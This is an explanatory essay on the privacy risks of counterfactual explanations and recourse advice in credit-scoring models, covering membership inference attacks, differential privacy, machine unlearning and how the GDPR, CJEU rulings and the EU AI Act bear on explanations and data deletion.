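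When the model was trained on the brainwave data without differential privacy, explanations raised the attack's accuracy from 58 to 77 percent. When it was trained with differential privacy at ε = 3, they raised it from 27 to 79 percent. The second increase is smaller than it looks, because an attacker who is right only 27 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question could reverse every answer and be right 73 percent of the time.

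These results are consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which at ε = 3 still allows very accurate attacks and covers only the model. Ezzeddine and colleagues trained the model privately but generated the explanations from the original data, using NICE, a method that copies feature values from the nearest training record with the desired outcome.

Private training at ε = 1 also reduced the model's accuracy, from 96 to 82 percent on the brainwave data and from 100 to 40 percent on the Wi-Fi data. On the brainwave data, private training had little effect on the distance between a file and its explanation.

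Other recent papers study image classifiers. *XposedMIA* (2026) extends distance-based attacks to counterfactual images and needs no shadow models. *DeepLeak* (2026) examines 15 explanation methods and proposes clipping, masking or adding noise to explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that these measures reduced leakage by 46.5 to 95 percent and made explanations at most 3.3 percent less useful on average.

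Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is unsafe in every setting and no defence works in every setting. They also point out that private training protects only the people in the training data. Some attacks reconstruct an applicant's file from a report on how much each feature contributed to the decision, even if her file was never used for training.

### A weaker guarantee from Kasneci's group

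Kasneci's own work on membership inference tries to reduce the loss of accuracy by protecting against a less powerful attacker. In *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023) argue that differential privacy makes assumptions that are too pessimistic for many applications. It protects even an extreme outlier from an attacker who knows or has chosen all the other training records. The attacker they consider can inspect the whole model and knows the population, but does not know the other training records and cannot plant any. The target is a random member of the population.

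The guarantee has a parameter μ. It makes recognising members at least as hard as deciding which of two bell curves a single number came from, when both have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are μ apart. At a false-alarm rate α, the attacker can find at most this share of members:

Φ(μ − Φ⁻¹(1 − α))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At μ = 0 the share equals the false-alarm rate, so the attacker does no better than guessing.

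This guarantee needs less noise because the other training records already provide some. In each training step, the developer averages the gradients of a batch of records. A record's gradient shows how that record would change the model's parameters. The attacker doesn't know the other records in the batch, so their random variation helps hide any one person's contribution. For a typical person, a single step with n records and d parameters gives a μ of about √(d/n). Larger batches and smaller models therefore protect people better, but people with unusual gradients are easier to detect.

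Any model that satisfies differential privacy also satisfies the corresponding version of the weaker guarantee, so the weaker guarantee never requires more noise. Leemann and colleagues compared the two on images, shopping records and the Adult dataset. At the same value of μ, the models were usually much more accurate under the weaker guarantee. On the image data, where they trained only the last layer of the network, they needed no noise for μ above 0.86, so the model kept its full accuracy.

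They call a μ of 0.86 a reasonable level of privacy. At that level, an attacker could find up to 7.1 percent of members at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, which is more than the 5.13 percent found by the strongest recourse attack on HELOC. The guarantee also averages over the population, so μ may understate how easily an unusual person can be identified.

Leemann and colleagues did not test the guarantee on recourse. Like differential privacy, it carries over to advice calculated from the protected model alone.

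## Does the law really demand things that cannot be combined?

Pawelczyk and colleagues say their deletion result calls into question whether two legal principles are compatible. Their argument assumes that people whom a model has treated unfavourably have a right to recourse, and that a company must update its model after deleting training data. For the second premise, they cite legal scholars who argued in 2018 that continuing to use the old model could be illegal. Both premises are disputed, and unless both hold, the 95 percent failure rate is evidence of a practical problem rather than a conflict between legal duties.

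### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human intervention, state her view and contest the decision.

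Under Article 15(1)(h), she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences of the processing. Neither article mentions advice on what to change. For years it was unclear whether she could even demand an explanation of her own case. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that she could not, because "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the GDPR's non-binding preamble.

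The right to be forgotten in Article 17 has conditions. A person can demand erasure if, for example, the company no longer needs the data, the processing was unlawful, or the person has withdrawn consent and there is no other legal basis for the processing. The company may keep data it needs for legal claims. A borrower who is still repaying a loan therefore can't normally make the bank erase the loan record. Article 17 contains no rule about models trained on the data, and under Article 7(3) withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful.

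### What the Court of Justice decided

Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on credit scores have settled part of the dispute over explanations. In the first, SCHUFA Holding (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, SCHUFA argued that it only supplies a score and that the bank decides. The Court held that the scoring is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on the score, a phrase quoted by the law firm Arthur Cox. Had the Court ruled otherwise, SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision, and the bank could have said that it did not know how the score was produced.

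The second is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency then gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should disclose its formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same rule over a year.

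The CJEU held instead that Article 15(1)(h) gives her a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every calculation step would not satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

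That describes a counterfactual explanation, so the Court accepts the format in principle. But it left the assessment to the national court and did not make the format compulsory. It also used the past tense, referring to what would have led to a different result. It said the main purpose of the explanation is to let people state their view and contest the decision, and it did not name getting approved at the next attempt as a purpose.

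A credit agency may not be able to give recourse, because it knows the score f but the bank or phone operator sets the threshold θ. The agency can explain how having fewer credit cards would change the score, but it doesn't know whether the new score would meet the threshold.

If companies may give counterfactual explanations, they also get to choose which one to give. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020 that whoever makes this choice gains power over the person who receives the explanation. A lender could tell an applicant to close two credit card accounts and leave out that her postcode also counted against her, which she might have wanted to contest. The judgment limits this freedom somewhat, because the explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used, and a sentence about credit cards would not do that if the model also used her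 postcode.

The Court also ruled that when an explanation contains other people's data, the company must hand the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. This procedure suits a file that visibly includes a third party's details. It helps little against membership inference, because the advice looks harmless and a lender would not know there was anything to submit.

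### Does erasure extend to the trained model?

Whether a lender may keep using a model after deleting some of its training data depends largely on whether the model still contains personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national supervisory authorities, rejected the view that a trained model is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, directly or through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks that a developer should test.

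The opinion also covers models whose developers used personal data unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, the unlawful training can affect whether its later use is lawful, and authorities can order corrective measures up to erasing the model. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach should not affect it. These passages concern data that was used unlawfully from the start, so they apply only by analogy to a customer who asks for erasure after lawful training.

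The second premise of the deletion paper is therefore true of only some models. The two conflicts are also connected, because the more a model's explanations reveal about its training data, the harder it is to call the model anonymous and the stronger the case that an erasure request requires refitting it. Refitting may invalidate the advice given to other people. If a model leaks almost nothing, a lender could argue that deleting the database row is enough. Strong differential privacy would support that argument, though a supervisory authority would still have to accept it.

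### Do the two rights conflict?

Suppose the model does contain personal data and the lender must refit it. The lender can still fulfil both duties by explaining yesterday's refusal, which the old model produced, and deleting a customer's data today. The applicant may find that the advice she received no longer works, but no article of the GDPR plainly guarantees that it will. If one did, a lender would also breach it by correcting a programming error or adjusting its model to a recession. On this reading, deletion can make advice less useful, but it does not conflict with a second legal duty.

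Advice that expires without notice arguably defeats the purpose of explaining, since an applicant who closes two accounts because of the lender's letter may have given up something of value. This objection is weak if the purpose is the one the CJEU emphasised, contesting a decision, because she can contest a refusal without knowing how the next model will judge her. It has more force under Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires fair and transparent processing. A lender that tells applicants what to change, without mentioning that it refits its model every month, leaves out something they need to know. That supports a duty to warn them about the refits, but hardly a duty to keep the old model.

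Explaining old decisions may conflict more directly with deletion. The explanation must describe the procedure actually applied, and requests can take years to resolve. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, more than five years passed between the Austrian court's order to provide information and the CJEU's judgment. A lender that has since erased the old model because it contained a deleted customer's data may be unable to reconstruct why it refused someone. It can avoid this by producing the explanation at the time of the decision and storing it in the applicant's file.

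### Pending reforms

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A fully automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. EDRi also criticises new grounds on which companies could refuse, delay or charge for access requests, which people use to obtain explanations under Article 15. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change to Article 22.

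The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament can begin once it has a position too, which Tomas Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). As of December 2026, the GDPR therefore still applies in its existing form.

The member states' text would let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of their "legitimate interest", with a right to object. The campaign group noyb calls this a digital expropriation and argues that mentioning the right to object adds nothing, since people already have it. If the text becomes law, fewer companies will need consent for training, so fewer people will be able to have their data deleted simply by withdrawing consent. They would have to object, and a company can reject an objection if it has compelling grounds. The reform could make the conflict between deletion and advice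 rarer by weakening the right to deletion.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to explanation. If a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects someone, that person can ask the system's user, here the lender, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. The leasing federation Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Like the GDPR, Article 86 concerns the decision already taken and does not mention advice.

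An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as credit to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amended *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so on its wording the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is unclear what a refused applicant can demand before December 2027.

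The amending act by the Council of the EU (2026) and the Parliament still exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A routine refit after a data deletion would probably not count as such a change. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

### What a lender can do

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that their method could help with data minimisation, the GDPR principle that a company should use no more personal data than it needs. A lender could identify the records that make advice unstable and leave them out from the start, but in their test, leaving out such records barely reduced the failure rate.

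The legal argument is also doubtful, because the lender may need the records that strongly shape the model. Influential records tend to belong to atypical people, and without them the model may judge similar applicants less accurately. In the example with three past customers, leaving out the one at (2, 5) would make the advice perfectly stable, because the line fits the other two exactly. But it would also remove the only customer with a feature value above 1, and the lender would tell the applicant to reach 4 instead of 2. A better use of the method would be to check influential records for errors, such as a mistyped income, which can be corrected without harming anyone.

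A simpler option is for the lender to state how long the advice is valid and that the model may change afterwards. This takes little effort and meets the objection about unannounced expiry, but the period is hard to choose. An applicant may need a year to pay off a debt, so advice that is valid for a month is of little use to her. And if the lender refits the model before the stated date, the date helps her only if the lender still honours the advice.

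The lender can honour its promise without keeping the old model. It only has to store a record that the applicant will be approved until 31 December if she has no more than three credit cards, her income has not fallen and she has missed no payments. When she reapplies, the lender checks these conditions first and uses the new model only if she does not meet them. The deleted customer's record is gone, and the new model does not have to make the same decisions as the old one.

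The cost of keeping the promise depends on how much the model has changed. In the example with 300 customers, the advised profile scores 3.993 under the new model instead of the required 4, so keeping the promise costs the lender almost nothing. With three customers, the profile scores 2, and the lender would have to approve someone with half the required score. Lenders must check whether borrowers are likely to repay, so the promise would need an exception for cases where the new model reveals a serious risk. That exception should be narrow, because a broad one would leave the promise with little value.

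The stored conditions still come from a model that the deleted record helped to fit. A limit of three credit cards in someone else's file hardly identifies the deleted customer, and attacks that use other people's advice mostly performed close to chance. But if a method copies real training records into the advice, the promised conditions could be the deleted customer's own data. The lender would then have to erase them as well.

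### Deletion can expose the people who stay

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that refitting without the deleted record can harm the people who remain in the data, even when the company retrains perfectly. The discussion so far has assumed that such refitting is at least good for privacy.

They begin with a median. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand euros, and a company publishes the median, 40 thousand. Alice, who earns 60 thousand, has her data deleted. Four incomes remain, so the company publishes the lower of the two middle ones, 30 thousand. Alice has now learned the income of someone who made no request, which she could not have done without the deletion.

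An exact median reveals somebody's value even without deletions, so Cohen and colleagues also constructed a task that a company can perform with differential privacy as long as nobody's data is deleted. The company holds a list of numbers. It counts how often each number occurs, divides that count by 3, and publishes roughly how many numbers have a remainder of 2. The attacker controls many entries, in which each number appears a multiple of three times. Each number appears at most once among the other people's entries.

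To test whether the number 7 is among them, he has two of his own 7s deleted, so that his remaining copies leave a remainder of 1. If another person's entry is also a 7, the remainder becomes 2 and the published count rises by one. He then deletes a third copy, which returns the remainder to its starting value, and moves on to the next test. Noise hides the answer for a single number, so he tests large groups of numbers at once. By combining enough results, he can reconstruct the other people's data unless the noise is very large.

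In this version, the attacker must control far more entries than he wants to uncover. Cohen and colleagues modified the task so that he needs to control only a handful, and this number grows only very slowly with the size of the data set. The attacker can then reconstruct almost the whole data set, whatever algorithm the company uses, provided the company retrains perfectly and publishes a sufficiently accurate result after each deletion.

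They built the task for the proof, and no lender publishes anything like it. The attacker also has to see a new result after every deletion. The proof therefore does not show that ordinary credit models leak in this way, but it does establish that perfect retraining, the standard against which most of the research measures machine unlearning, does not by itself guarantee privacy.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different standard, under which an attacker who requests deletions should learn nothing about the remaining people beyond what the first result and the deleted values already implied. An exact sum meets this standard, because anyone who knows the old sum and the deleted value can calculate the new sum. A lender could sensibly process several deletions in one refit, within the time the law allows, so that an attacker has fewer versions of the model to compare. Honouring old advice also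 helps a little, because the lender then does not have to send everyone new advice after each refit.

### Kasneci's own position

Little is on record about Kasneci's own views on data protection law or its reform. The claim that deletion and recourse may be incompatible and the proposal on data minimisation both come from a paper with four authors. On both the withdrawal of consent and data minimisation, the paper cites earlier legal work by Asia Biega and Michèle Finck, so its legal framing probably owes at least as much to Biega as to Kasneci. Kasneci was chief technology officer of SCHUFA until the year before the CJEU's judgment, but the company's position in court was not necessarily his own.

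His most direct contribution to a question of data protection is *I Prefer not to Say* (2024), a paper by Tobias Leemann, Martin Pawelczyk, Christian Eberle and Kasneci. It studies models that use optional personal data, such as the driving records that some car insurers invite customers to share. Refusing to share can itself be informative. Suppose that claims average €500 per customer, but €400 among those who share their driving record and €600 among an equally large group who don't. An insurer that set prices using an ordinary model would charge the customers who kept their data private €600, although they would have paid €500 if it had never asked.

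Leemann and colleagues argue that the refusal deserves protection as well. They define a standard called Protected User Consent, under which a model may use only information that people have actively agreed to share and may not infer anything from their choice not to share the rest. They also give a training method that meets this standard with any type of model, and they find that a company can still benefit from the data people choose to share. They conclude that privacy and accuracy are not fundamentally opposed in that setting.
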